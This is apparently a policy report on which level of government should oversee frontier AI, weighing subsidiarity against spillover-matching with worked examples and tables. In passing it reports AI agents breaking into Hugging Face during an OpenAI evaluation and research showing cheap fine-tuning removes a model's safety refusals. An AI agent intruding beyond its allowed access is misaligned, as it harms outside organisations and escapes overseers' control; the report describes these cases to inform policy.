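# Assigning Frontier AI Oversight to Levels of Government: Subsidiarity and Externality Matching

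## The question, the levels of government and the two rules

Frontier AI oversight is public authorities' supervision of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that can afford to build them. American states, national governments and the European Union have all begun to write rules for it, often for the same companies. How to divide the work among them is a question about federalism, and people were debating two general answers to it long before large AI models existed. The principle of subsidiarity, which comes from Catholic social teaching, assigns a task to the lowest level of government that can do it adequately. The rule that economists of federalism favor assigns it to the lowest level whose borders contain its effects.

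Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice of government can matter. In the first, a developer opens a data center in a rural county and strains the county's power supply. This harms people who live and work on the same power lines, most of whom vote in the county. In the second, someone uses a frontier model to help make a pathogen. The user may live in one country and the developer in another, and an outbreak could reach people who have never heard of either. Which government should oversee the data center, and which should oversee the model?

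The obvious choices, the county for the data center and a national government or something larger for the model, are both open to question. Power grids cross county lines, so a shortage in one county can raise bills in the next, and a state utility regulator may be a better fit. *Subsidiarity in the Age of AI*, a statement by CAPP-USA, the American affiliate of a Vatican foundation, also lists the environmental harm from massive data centers among the problems that no city or state can resolve alone. As for disease, a local clinic will probably see the first patients, whichever level of government tests the model. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, cite disease control as a policy whose proper level is still debated. They observe that many people regard it as a job for national and supranational coordination, but that gaps in information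 and political realities also create reasons for local action.

### The basic terms

Much of the trouble in these cases comes from asking who should oversee a whole object that has several effects. It is easier to ask who should carry out each oversight function, meaning one separable task of supervision, such as testing models, auditing developers, collecting incident reports or policing a particular use. A single model can require all of these functions, and they need not belong to the same level of government. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few developers make at very high cost.

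The levels of government are local, state or provincial, national, supranational and global. The European Union is the most important supranational case for AI. The global level is the exception because it has treaties and organizations but no government with its own voters and taxes.

An externality, or spillover, is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the group that makes the decision. The economist Charles Tiebout gave an example in *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*: one community sprays for mosquitoes and its neighbor does not, but the neighbor's residents still get fewer bites. A community internalizes an effect when its borders include everyone the effect reaches. If the two communities merged, everyone who benefits from the spraying would live in the community that decides on it.

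This matters because officials answer to their own voters. As Agrawal and colleagues explain, following the economist Wallace Oates, a jurisdiction that counts only local benefits and costs will provide too little of anything that also helps its neighbors. The argument extends fairly easily to AI. If a state with 5% of the country's people pays for thorough testing of a model sold nationwide, and the model's dangers fall evenly across the population, then 95% of the protection goes to people who neither vote nor pay taxes in that state. Its legislature may fund the testing anyway, but it can't be relied on to do so.

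### Subsidiarity

The classic statement of subsidiarity is in *Quadragesimo Anno*, a papal encyclical on labor and the social order (Pius XI, 1931). Pius XI complained that individualism had nearly wiped out the associations that once stood between the person and the state, and that the state had taken over all their burdens and was overwhelmed. His remedy was the principle that it is "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to hand a larger body what smaller ones can do.

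The associations Pius XI had in mind included guilds and professions as well as public authorities, so the principle was never only about layers of government. It also requires a larger body to support its members and never absorb them. He conceded that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond small associations, and he kept for the state the work that it alone can do, which he described as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". Those tasks are close to a regulator's, so the encyclical does not support an argument against all national oversight of AI.

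Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, bases the preference for the smaller body on human dignity, on the view that people are most fully human when they make decisions and solve problems as close as possible to those affected. Political philosophers have a secular version of this argument. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes from the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal a distinction between two sides of subsidiarity. The allocation side puts authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The self-determination side holds that a community has reason to govern itself on matters that mainly affect it, even where a higher authority would be more efficient.

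Subsidiarity entered European Union law through the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. According to von Hagen (2002), in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the treaty's version essentially leaves a policy with the lowest level of government unless someone proves that this level cannot do the job satisfactorily. The legal test that EU institutions now apply has more parts, but whoever wants to move a task to a higher level still bears the burden of proof.

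Catholic writers have already applied subsidiarity to AI. The Vatican's 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*, which CAPP-USA quotes, places responsibility for managing the technology on every level of society. In CAPP-USA's division of the work, local communities look for biased algorithms in schools, hiring and medicine, national governments write the legal safeguards, and international bodies handle issues such as autonomous weapons. CAPP-USA admits that local bodies without money or expertise may simply defer to higher ones, and it asks higher levels to pay for training and local ethics boards. But it does not explain how to tell when a level is competent, and the rule of assigning work to the "lowest competent level" depends on such a test. A hospital board may know its patients far better than a federal agency does and still be unable to test the model behind its diagnostic tool.

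### The economic rule

Economists came to the question through public spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Federalism* defines the field as the study of how to divide responsibilities among federal, state and local governments to improve economic efficiency and meet other policy aims. Its basic rule, which goes back to Olson's *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969), is that the area that benefits from a public service should match the borders of the government that runs and pays for it. By this rule, towns should provide street lighting and the national government should provide defense.

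Von Hagen points out that, under Olson's rule, a government can be too small for a policy, so that the policy's effects spill over to neighbors, or too large, so that they reach only a small part of its territory. Economists call the second mismatch an internality, and it also reduces welfare. For example, if a national parliament had to approve the grid connection of every data center, most of the members voting would represent people with nothing at stake. Von Hagen therefore finds that Olson's rule favors neither central nor local government as such.

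Taken literally, the rule would require a separate government for nearly every service. Von Hagen cites two economists, Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger, who came close to proposing this. Their jurisdictions would overlap, with borders drawn to fit each task, so the district for schools need not match the district for universities. But administration has costs, and most borders are already set. In practice, the rule means choosing the smallest existing government whose territory contains the effects.

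The field's best-known result comes from Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). When a service has no spillovers and central provision brings no savings, letting each jurisdiction have the level that suits it is at least as good as imposing one level on all, and usually better. Oates's case for local choice weakens as more of a service's effects fall on other jurisdictions.

Oates later applied the same idea to pollution in an article for Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. He argued that local governments should handle pollution that stays within their borders, while pollution that crosses state or local borders needs a national approach. Carbon dioxide needs a global one, because it affects the climate the same way wherever it is emitted. Oates noted that American law did not follow this logic. Congress had the federal government set air quality standards in 1970 but left water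 quality standards to the states in 1972.

Oates's favorite example was a federal rule from 2000 that cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water by 80 percent nationwide. Compliance cost under $1 per household per year in New York City and over $300 in very small rural districts. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the rule would save about 20 to 30 lives a year nationally, but Oates thought the estimate so uncertain that the true figure might be zero. Drinking water mostly affects the people who drink it, so he would have let each district choose its own standard. He still wanted the federal agency to supply the science on damage and costs, since a small district cannot produce it. AI oversight could be divided the same way, with the federal government providing knowledge and lower levels of government setting standards.

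Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey, two American law professors, turned the economics into a rule for regulators in 1996. Under their matching principle, the size of the area a pollution source affects should determine which level of government regulates it. They used the principle chiefly to argue for moving authority from the federal government to the states, because they thought federal regulators were handling much pollution that never left the state it came from. But the same principle would assign a harm that spreads across the country to the federal government.

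In 2010, the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel proposed a constitutional version, which they called collective action federalism. It interprets Article I, Section 8 of the US Constitution, which lists the powers of Congress. In *The Theory of Collective Action Federalism*, a summary for a legal blog, Siegel writes that the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 first wanted Congress to legislate wherever the states were "separately incompetent", and that a committee then turned this formula into the list. He and Cooter read most of the list as a response to problems that states create or suffer when each acts alone, either because effects cross state lines or because a national market needs common rules.

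Siegel tests the reading on two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Lopez*, the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. One state's failure to police its schools does little to undermine another state's ban, so the matter is local. In *Gonzales v. Raich*, the Court upheld federal power over marijuana grown for medical use in California. The drug trade crosses state borders, and permissive rules in California could make policing harder in Arizona. On this view, which level has authority depends on whether the states can reach the goal separately, not on whether the activity is labeled "economic activity".

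A spillover does not automatically justify action by the higher level, however, because states sometimes cooperate without being forced to. A scholarly reply, *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine?*, gives the joint work of state attorneys general as an example, but grants that such coalitions cannot bind their members and may struggle to detect cheating. Siegel himself, in *What Collective Action Federalism Is and Is Not*, leaves open how far interstate spillovers extend and how much proof courts should demand from Congress. People will disagree most about these questions when a technology is this new.

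### Where the rules part

The two rules often give the same result. A town that cannot contain a harm usually cannot control it adequately either, so both rules move the task up. They differ when the lower level does an acceptable job and the higher level would do a better one. According to Von Hagen, the test under subsidiarity is whether the lower level can perform a task satisfactorily, while the efficiency rule requires the optimal arrangement. Satisfactory performance is a much weaker standard, so subsidiarity leaves more tasks at the lower level.

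Suppose ten states each run an office that collects reports of AI failures in their own hospitals. Each office costs $2 million a year and does its job adequately, and failures in one state do not affect patients in another. A single national office could handle the same reports for $8 million a year. Residents of each state like having an office that knows their hospitals and would together pay $0.5 million a year to keep it.

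| | Ten state offices | One national office |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $20 million | $8 million |
| Value residents lose from poorer local fit | none | $5 million |
| Total | $20 million | $13 million |

The economic rule assigns the function to the national government, for a gain of $7 million a year. Subsidiarity leaves it with the states because they can do the work. If residents valued having their own office at $1.5 million per state, the national option would cost $23 million in total, and both rules would assign the function to the states.

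An economist can reply that the calculation already counts self-government as something people would pay for. That is true, but the disagreement remains. For Pius XI, taking work from a body that can do it is wrong even if it saves $7 million. Under the economic rule, a large enough saving can outweigh the value people place on self-government.

Some economists also put the burden of proof on those who would move tasks to a higher level of government, for practical rather than theological reasons. Von Hagen describes a school that sees politicians as self-interested and wants tasks kept at lower levels so that governments must compete for residents and firms. Members of that school expect power to drift upward over time, and they would give local citizens something like a veto over transfers of power.

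The presumption can fail when harms cross borders. A state may protect its own residents well enough but leave everyone else exposed, and whether that is adequate depends on whose safety the task was meant to secure. In the pathogen case, the aim has to include protecting everyone an outbreak could reach, or an arrangement that fails most of them will satisfy subsidiarity. So, at least for harms of this kind, a defender of subsidiarity also needs to work out where the effects fall, as the economists do.

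The report therefore starts with the exact content of Oates's theorem. It then separates the oversight functions and traces the reach of each harm, meaning the area where the injured people live. Next, it traces who bears the cost of a rule, since a state's rules can impose costs on people elsewhere, just as dangers from elsewhere can reach the state. It also considers the quality of the higher level of government, because a government whose borders are wide enough to contain a harm may still be slow, captured or unwilling to act. The worked cases then cover the United States, the European Union and other federations, and finally the harms that no government's borders contain.

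## What the decentralization theorem proves

Oates's theorem is that letting each local government choose its own level of a service is at least as good as having the central government set one level for everybody. It holds when everyone who benefits from the service lives in the jurisdiction that provides it, and a given level of the service costs the same whichever government provides it.

The theorem holds because each local government can choose any level that the center might set. If a local government chooses a different level, it does so because its residents are better off that way, and nobody outside its borders gains or loses. So no place does worse than under the uniform level, and every place whose best level differs from it does better.

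The argument also relies on local officials who know what their residents want and act on it. According to van Zeben's *Regulatory Competence Allocation*, the theorem grew out of work in public finance that assumed whichever government provides a service tries to maximize social welfare. Oates didn't claim that his theorem could settle real cases. His *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) calls the principles for assigning functions "rough guidelines" and observes that a service provided locally in one country may be provincial or national in another.

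### An illustration with two states

Suppose two states inspect the AI tools in their hospitals. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the logic. When a state does s hours of inspection per month, an extra hour is worth 120 − s dollars in state A and 60 − s dollars in state B, perhaps because A's hospitals use more AI. An hour costs $30 in either state.

Each state should add hours until the next one is worth only what it costs. For A, 120 − s = 30 gives 90 hours. For B, 60 − s = 30 gives 30 hours.

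If a central government orders the same number of hours in A and B, its best choice is 60. At 60 hours, one more hour in A would bring $60 in benefits and cost $30. This net gain of $30 shrinks steadily to zero at 90 hours, so the gains that A misses form a triangle 30 hours wide and $30 high, with an area of $450. In B, the hours between 30 and 60 cost more than they are worth, and the loss is also $450. The total loss from uniformity is therefore $900 a month.

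The loss depends on how far apart the two states' preferred hours are. If they wanted 70 and 50 hours, a uniform 60 would lose only $100, so a third of the gap produces a ninth of the loss. Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, argue more generally that the case for local provision is weaker where the best level varies little from place to place.

These differences have to be between jurisdictions, but people also differ within them. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, doubts that people in smaller communities are always more alike, citing the city of Toronto, which has more than 120 ethnic groups. If the residents of A disagree with each other about AI as much as they disagree with the residents of B, separate state rules will please few additional people.

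### When the benefits cross the border

Suppose next that some patients in each state's hospitals live in the other state. A share k of the benefit of every inspection hour then goes to the neighbor, and each state counts only the remaining 1 − k. State A adds hours until (1 − k)(120 − s) = 30, which gives 120 − 30/(1 − k) hours. B chooses 60 − 30/(1 − k) hours, or none if that number is negative. The total benefit of an hour is the same as before, so the best levels are still 90 hours for A and 30 for B.

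| Share of benefits that crosses the border (k) | Hours in A | Hours in B | Loss under local choice | Loss under a uniform 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 30 | $0 | $900 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | $100 | $900 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 | $900 | $900 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | $4,500 | $900 |

Until B reaches zero, each state falls short of its best level by 30/(1 − k) − 30 = 30k/(1 − k) hours. The loss in each state is half the square of its shortfall, by the same triangle as before, so together they lose [30k/(1 − k)]² dollars. The loss under uniformity is 30² dollars. The two losses break even when k/(1 − k) = 1, which means k = 0.5.

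At that point, A inspects for 60 hours under either arrangement. B inspects for 30 hours too few when it decides for itself and 30 too many under the uniform rule, and the two errors are equally harmful. Beyond that point, B stays at zero hours, while A keeps cutting its hours until it also reaches zero at k = 0.75.

The break-even share of one half comes from the example's numbers. If the states' best levels lie d hours above and below their average, and an hour costs c dollars, the break-even share is d/(c + d), provided that B does not reach zero hours before that point. States that wanted 70 and 50 hours would break even at 0.25. The more the states differ, the larger the spillover has to be before a uniform rule does better. A higher cost per hour lowers the break-even share, because a state that counts only part of the benefit cuts back further when each hour is expensive.

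Economists have found the same pattern in more general models. Agrawal and colleagues report that Besley and Coate, who modeled two communities with varied tastes, favored local provision when spillovers are weak and central provision when they are strong. In *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, Koethenbuerger (2007) models two regions that each benefit from a fraction of the other's spending. He finds that the advantage of local choice can at first grow as that fraction rises. This happens when the region that values the service more spends heavily for its own benefit. For example, with preference weights of 2 and 7, fairly elastic demand and no spillovers, his formulas give total spending of 53 under local choice and 40.5 under a uniform rule. Once there are spillovers, neighbors also benefit from the higher local spending. But as spillovers grow, the ranking still changes at most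 once, from local to central. Koethenbuerger cautions that it might change more often if local choice had other defects or central choice had other advantages.

### A center that can vary its rules

The case for local choice depends heavily on the center having to order the same 60 hours in both places. A center that could order 90 hours in A and 30 in B would lose nothing at any value of k, so it would tie with local choice when k is zero and beat it at every higher value. Oates (1999), in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism*, conceded that a benevolent planner with perfect information could prescribe the right level for each place, which would leave no need for decentralization.

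In his 2002 paper, Oates gives two reasons to expect uniformity from a central agency. The agency has trouble learning what people in each place want, and even if it knew, politicians would face strong pressure to treat all areas equally.

Breton doubts the uniformity assumption. He notes that Oates's 1972 book makes it true by definition, because Oates would classify a center that copied every local choice as a federal system. Actual central governments do vary their policies. Canada's federal government manages different fish stocks differently and pursues different aims on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and French prefects adapt national policies to local conditions. Breton adds that people sometimes prefer a uniform rule, as with the right to a passport. He also cites the economist Paul Seabright's more cautious version of the assumption, which is only that centralized systems tend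 to produce more uniform policies than decentralized ones. This version is easier to believe, and the trade-off still holds under it.

In practice, one can compare the center's likely error with the states' likely shortfall. A center that misjudges each state's best level by 10 hours loses $100 in total, the same amount that local choice loses at k = 0.25. The center does better if its error is smaller or the spillover is larger.

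The center can also fix one part of a policy and let lower governments decide the rest. Breton's example is the Canada Health Act, which sets some minimum standards for health programs that the provinces run. In the two-state case with k = 0.5, a national minimum of 30 hours would leave A at 60 and raise B from 0 to 30. That would cut the loss from $900 to $450, and the center would not need to know what A wants.

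### Savings from scale

Suppose there are no spillovers, but the center can provide an hour of inspection for less than $30. At about $23 an hour, a uniform central rule does as well as the two states acting separately. In this example, a saving of roughly a quarter is enough to make up for the poorer fit.

Fixed costs can outweigh the loss from uniformity. If inspectors need a laboratory that costs $1,000 a month, two states pay for two laboratories, while the center pays for only one. This saves $1,000, which exceeds the $900 lost to uniformity. With 50 states, half like A and half like B, the center would save $49,000 and lose $22,500.

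Wallis and Oates explain where such savings come from. Some services can serve more people without leaving less for anyone else, so the cost per person falls as the population grows. Others, such as a zoo or a museum, require a large outlay before anyone benefits. Wallis and Oates also found that the states' share of combined state and local spending in the United States rose from 12.4 percent in 1902 to 40.5 percent in 1982, mostly because the states took on large new services such as highways and universities. They think this made economic sense because a road network that links towns needs a government above the towns. Model testing is a new service of this kind, and few lower governments have an established program to lose.

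But moving a rule to a higher level does not by itself produce the savings. The federal arsenic rule that Oates criticized in Resources did not make small water systems any larger, so their customers still faced the high cost. The states in the example could also share one laboratory and still choose their own hours, which would save $1,000 without losing the $900.

### Bargains and grants between governments

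States may be able to deal with a spillover by agreement. At k = 0.5, A inspects for 60 hours and B for none. Suppose they agree to raise these to 90 and 30. A's additional hours cost it $900 and produce $1,350 in benefits, half of which goes to B, so A loses $225 on them. But B's additional hours bring A $675. Each state ends up $450 better off, and together they recover the whole $900 without any payment between them.

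Either state could gain $225 by going back to its old hours while the other kept its promise. But two neighbors can watch each other, and each knows that cheating would probably end the deal.

A large group is much harder to hold together. If 50 states like A share the benefits of each state's inspections equally, and all of them join the agreement, each has a net gain of $4,050 a month. If one leaves, the other 49 still do best by inspecting for about 89 hours each. The state that left gets about $6,600 a month from their work and pays for no inspections of its own, so every other state has the same reason to leave.

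Agrawal and colleagues describe models by the economists Myers and Wellisch in which communities reach efficient levels without a central government. Two communities voluntarily pay each other to prevent migration that neither wants, and the payments also lead them to take account of spillovers. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that such results may be exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency.

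A central government can also pay for the spillover and leave the decision with the states. Agrawal and colleagues, following Oates, describe matching grants, which cover part of a lower government's spending and rise with the size of the spillover. In the two-state example, if the center pays a share k of the cost of each hour, A again chooses 90 hours and B 30. The center has to estimate how much of the benefit crosses the border but doesn't have to know what either state wants.

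However, taxes distort people's choices. *Does Nature Limit Environmental Federalism?* (Smith, Schwabe and Mansfield, 1997) cites estimates that this distortion makes a dollar of public money cost the economy $1.30 to $1.50. At k = 0.5, the grant raises total public spending by $1,800, so the extra cost would use up $540 to $900 of the $900 gain. A matching grant also does little when a rule's main cost falls on companies rather than on the state budget.

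### Which assumptions fit AI oversight

The condition that benefits stay inside the border fits many local uses of AI. If a school district buys poor tutoring software, most of the harm falls on its own pupils. The condition fails badly for dangers that come from the model itself. If such a danger is spread evenly over the country and testing costs $30 an hour, a state with 5% of the population would pay for no testing unless the first hour were worth more than $600 to the country as a whole.

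Between these extremes, deciding whose benefits to count can be hard. Smith and colleagues studied nutrient pollution in North Carolina's Neuse River and showed that how much pollution control passes a cost-benefit test can depend on which areas are counted. They also argue that a river can matter to people who live beyond its physical reach. If the same were true of AI, a city's use of facial recognition would no longer be purely local once people elsewhere objected to it. Very little would then count as local, so defenders of local choice have good reason to distinguish harm from disapproval.

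Equal costs at every level are plausible for hospital visits and complaints, where the work grows with the number of sites, but not for testing frontier models. Testing requires expensive computing, scarce specialists and access to the developer, and every state that uses a model can use the same test results.

A national government could let A and B set different rules for hospitals, but it could not easily give them different levels of a safeguard that a developer builds in during training, because both states use the same model. Koethenbuerger leaves pure public goods out of his analysis for a similar reason, since their uniformity comes from the good itself and not from any weakness of the central government. Suppose the hours of inspection were hours of safety testing on one shared model, and the developer met the stricter state's demand. Both states would get 90 hours, and B would lose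 $1,800, twice the combined loss under the central government's uniform 60. (Step two covers who pays for such a rule.) Local choice still has its usual advantage for safeguards that a developer can change by location, such as age checks or notices to users.

Local knowledge is of no use for some questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The developer has most of the relevant information, and a state has no advantage in getting it.

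The theorem also leaves out competition for companies. A state might accept weak oversight to keep a developer from moving away. Oates thought economists had exaggerated this danger. He cited several studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states. None found that the states cut spending on pollution control or let environmental quality decline. These findings are only modestly reassuring for AI, because there are few frontier developers and losing one could cost a state a great deal.

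Local choice can also produce knowledge, a benefit that is missing from a comparison of fixed levels. In Resources, Oates wrote that state and local experiments with emissions trading made possible the national program that cut sulfur pollution after 1990. States could learn in the same way which rules for AI in schools or hiring work well, since results would appear within a few years. Rules meant to prevent a rare catastrophe are harder to compare this way, because fifty different rules might all look successful until one failed.

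## Step one: separate the oversight functions and trace how far each harm reaches

Oates's theorem deals with one service at a time, such as hospital inspection. AI is used in many services, so there is no single answer to which level of government should regulate it. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* finds state AI laws in education, employment, housing, healthcare and insurance, among other fields. A faulty tenant-screening program and a stolen frontier model are both AI problems, but they harm different people in different places.

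The environmental lawyer Daniel Esty met the same difficulty with pollution. *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996) argues against a general presumption in favor of either the states or the federal government, because one environmental problem often contains several subproblems that suit different levels. Suppose a chemical leaks from a dump into a town's wells. Finding out how poisonous the chemical is takes toxicologists, and the answer is the same in every town, so a national laboratory could do that work. How much to spend on cleaning the wells depends on how many people drink from them and what else the town needs, so the town council could decide that. If the groundwater flows under a state line, the neighboring state also has an interest in stopping the leak, and both state governments could be involved.

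An AI failure also raises separate questions. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant, which runs on a frontier model, sends home a patient who needed a bed. Whether nurses could overrule the assistant concerns only that hospital, but every hospital that uses the underlying model needs to know whether it makes the same mistake elsewhere. A local court can hear the patient's claim for compensation without settling either question.

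*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, already separates these issues. It concentrates on the governance of the models themselves and leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of large data centers, treating them as related questions for other experts.

### The functions

Eight functions cover most of what governments now do or propose to do about frontier AI. The last column of the table shows whom each function protects, because where those people are determines how large a jurisdiction the function needs.

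| Function | What officials do | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on training and security | Set conditions for building a model and guarding it against theft | Anyone whom a dangerous or stolen model could injure |
| Model testing | Measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards work | Anyone whom the model could injure |
| Audits | Check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety plan | Anyone whom the model could injure |
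| Incident reports | Collect accounts of failures, look for patterns and issue warnings | The people near each failure and everyone who uses the same product |
| Rules on use | Limit what an employer, school or hospital may do with AI | Mostly that body's workers, pupils or patients |
| Liability | Decide who compensates an injured person | The injured person, and others if the prospect of paying makes companies more careful |
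| Data-center siting | Grant or refuse permits for land, power and water | People near the site and on the same power grid |
| Emergency response | Contain the damage and restore services | People where the damage occurs, and others if it can spread |

Testing and auditing are easy to confuse. A test examines the model, while an audit examines the company, so a model that passes every test can still be stored on a poorly secured server. Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators because both can reveal information that a developer does not publish. Whistleblower protections mostly help auditors, while safe harbors mostly help testers.

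Some functions can be divided further. Suppose a fault in a medical chatbot injures one user in 500,000 each year, and investigators need 20 similar reports before they recognize it. A state with a million users would receive two reports a year, so it would take ten years to notice the fault. A national office covering 60 million users would receive 120 a year and notice it in two months. But people in the state can more easily interview the patient and inspect the clinic. The states could therefore investigate each case and send the results to a national office that looks for patterns.

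Acting on a pattern is also a separate function. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks a reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. A medical regulator could restrict the chatbot in the example even if another agency had found the fault.

Separating the functions can go too far. If eight agencies each took one function, there would be 28 pairs of agencies that might need to share information, and a developer could receive eight sets of questions about one model. A better approach is to analyze the functions separately and then group those that protect the same people. Training rules, model testing and audits have nearly the same reach, so one body could reasonably do all three. Data-center siting has a different reach, and a body that tests models has no particular reason to control it.

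Existing law has some of this structure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes frontier rules as a layer on top of older rules for fields such as housing and consumer protection. He sees this as an advantage because regulators in each field can keep to the subjects they know, while the frontier rules address dangers that only the most capable models pose.

### The line between development and use

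A common proposal reduces the list to two functions, with the national government regulating how companies develop models and the states regulating how people use them. This has some appeal, since one training run serves customers everywhere, while a school or hospital uses AI in a particular place. It also gives sensible results in easy cases. A state has little reason to write its own rules for protecting a training cluster from foreign spies, and Congress has little reason to decide how a school district uses tutoring software.

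Open-weight models do not fit the line well. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers. Bommasani and colleagues' examples of frontier models in March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which all have open weights. Publication comes after training and before any particular use. The developer cannot recall the copies, and punishing misuse by its own residents does not protect a state from people who misuse the model elsewhere. So the decision to publish has a very wide reach, even if most downloads lead to harmless local uses. Publication also spreads benefits widely, such as letting researchers study the model, so a government cannot decide whether to allow it from its reach alone.

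Fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model, can create local or global risks. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records and keeps the result in-house, the people at risk are its patients, but a rule that assigns all training to the national government would send this case there too. Someone else could fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and publish the result for anyone in the world to use.

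The amount of computing used to modify a model does not measure how far the resulting harm could spread. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the refusals from a Meta model for less than $200. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than $200 can buy. The guidelines may still be a sensible way to avoid burdening small firms.

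A model can also gain abilities without any further training. Caputo observed in early 2025 that companies were increasingly improving results by having models do more computing when they are used, which the industry calls reasoning. He argued that a government that looks only at training will miss abilities a system gains afterward. This holds whether or not the older method of ever-larger training runs had reached a limit, which he acknowledged was disputed. Caputo also warned that the EU's AI Act is written around "models", while systems and agents built from them might become significant sources of risk.

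Companies also set safeguards when they release a product, such as filters and age checks. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of real people, the social network X announced that it would block such requests in places where the images were illegal. A company can therefore vary some safeguards by location, which is an argument for letting lower levels of government choose them. But X's block depended on the user's location, so a user in a permissive country could still make an image of a woman in a strict one. Age checks have less of this problem because they restrict the same children they are meant to protect.

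The hardest case is autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves, such as running programs and visiting websites. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI described the incident the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An internal evaluation is part of development on almost any definition, yet this one harmed an outside company without any customer having used the product. The simple division would at least have given the national government authority over the evaluation, but it would have been wrong to assume that development harms nobody until a product goes on sale.

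These cases are easier to sort by asking whom a decision could injure and whether the person making it can confine its effects to one place. Publishing a model's weights could injure people anywhere, and the developer cannot confine the effects. A hospital that fine-tunes a private model puts its own patients at risk and can keep the model within the hospital. A company can turn on an age check in one state to protect the minors there. An agent test is local only if the agent runs on a sealed computer and cannot reach the open internet.

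### How far the harms reach

A harm can be common to every state without spilling over from one state to another. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one in every 100,000 teenage users in all fifty states. If Ohio can make the company change the chatbot it offers in Ohio, then Ohio can protect its own teenagers whatever Indiana does.

If Indiana's weak oversight let someone make a pathogen, the disease could reach Ohio however strict Ohio's own rules were. A harm can be recognized as a spillover when a state cannot protect its residents from it by regulating what happens inside its own borders.

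The table applies this test. "None" means that no single government's territory contains the harm. The European Union contains somewhat more than its individual member countries do, but no harm marked "None" would reliably stop at its borders.

| Harm | Usual reach | Worst-case reach | Lowest level that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center power and water | Customers of one utility, users of one water source | Everyone on a power grid or river that serves several states | Local or state for most water; national for a shared grid |
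| AI-only firing decisions | Workers at one employer | Workers in many states whose employers use the same faulty software | State, because it can bind employers for the jobs inside its borders |
| Intimate deepfakes | One victim and the people who know her | Victims in many countries, from one popular tool | State for a local offender; none for a tool or website abroad |
| Fraud | Victims who live far from the criminal | Victims of one criminal group in many countries | National for a domestic group; none for a foreign one |
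| Chatbots and minors | One child and the child's family | Children wherever the company offers the product | State, if it can control what the company offers there |
| Intrusion by agents | One organization and its customers | Many organizations and their customers in several countries | National if everyone involved is in one country; otherwise none |
| Large cyberattacks | Several organizations, often in different countries | Hospitals, power and banking in many countries | None |
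| Biological weapons | No established pattern with AI; a small attack could stay in one region | A pandemic | National for a contained attack; none for a pandemic |
| Loss of control | No known case | Everyone | None |

The first row shows why power and water need separate treatment. A data center's strain on a well or small river stays nearby, so a county or state can usually weigh it against the jobs and taxes. Electricity, however, is often sold through a shared market. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves around 67 million people across all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C. Every year it pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added about $9.3 billion to these payments for a single year. That is about $140 for each person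 PJM serves. A Virginia county that approves a data center collects the property tax, while people in Ohio and New Jersey pay part of the higher power cost.

Each state can regulate firing decisions made with software, even when one error in that software can affect people across the country. A single company can sell the same software to thousands of employers. In 2025, a federal court in California let a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software go forward on behalf of older applicants nationwide. But a state can still bar employers within its borders from dismissing anyone on a program's decision alone, and this protects its workers even if the state next door has no such rule. There may be good reasons for a national rule, such as the cost of many different state rules, but harm crossing state borders is not one of them.

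The same reasoning applies to chatbots and minors, with more doubt about whether a state can enforce its rules. In January 2026, Google and the California chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas over harm to their children. Each suit was about a particular child, and what happened to a child in Texas did not injure one in Colorado. A state rule could have protected that state's children if Character.AI had followed it. Teenagers can lie about their age or location, though, so the rule might protect fewer of them than the table suggests.

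Deepfakes and fraud can be local or international. When a student makes a fake nude image of a classmate, the school and the local police can identify both students. The Grok images reached much further. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. None of these authorities could protect all the victims, although California was best placed to act against a company headquartered there.

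Working across borders also makes fraudsters harder to arrest. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. In 2025, according to a State Department cable, an impostor used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A state can educate its residents and compensate victims, but it has little power over a criminal in another country.

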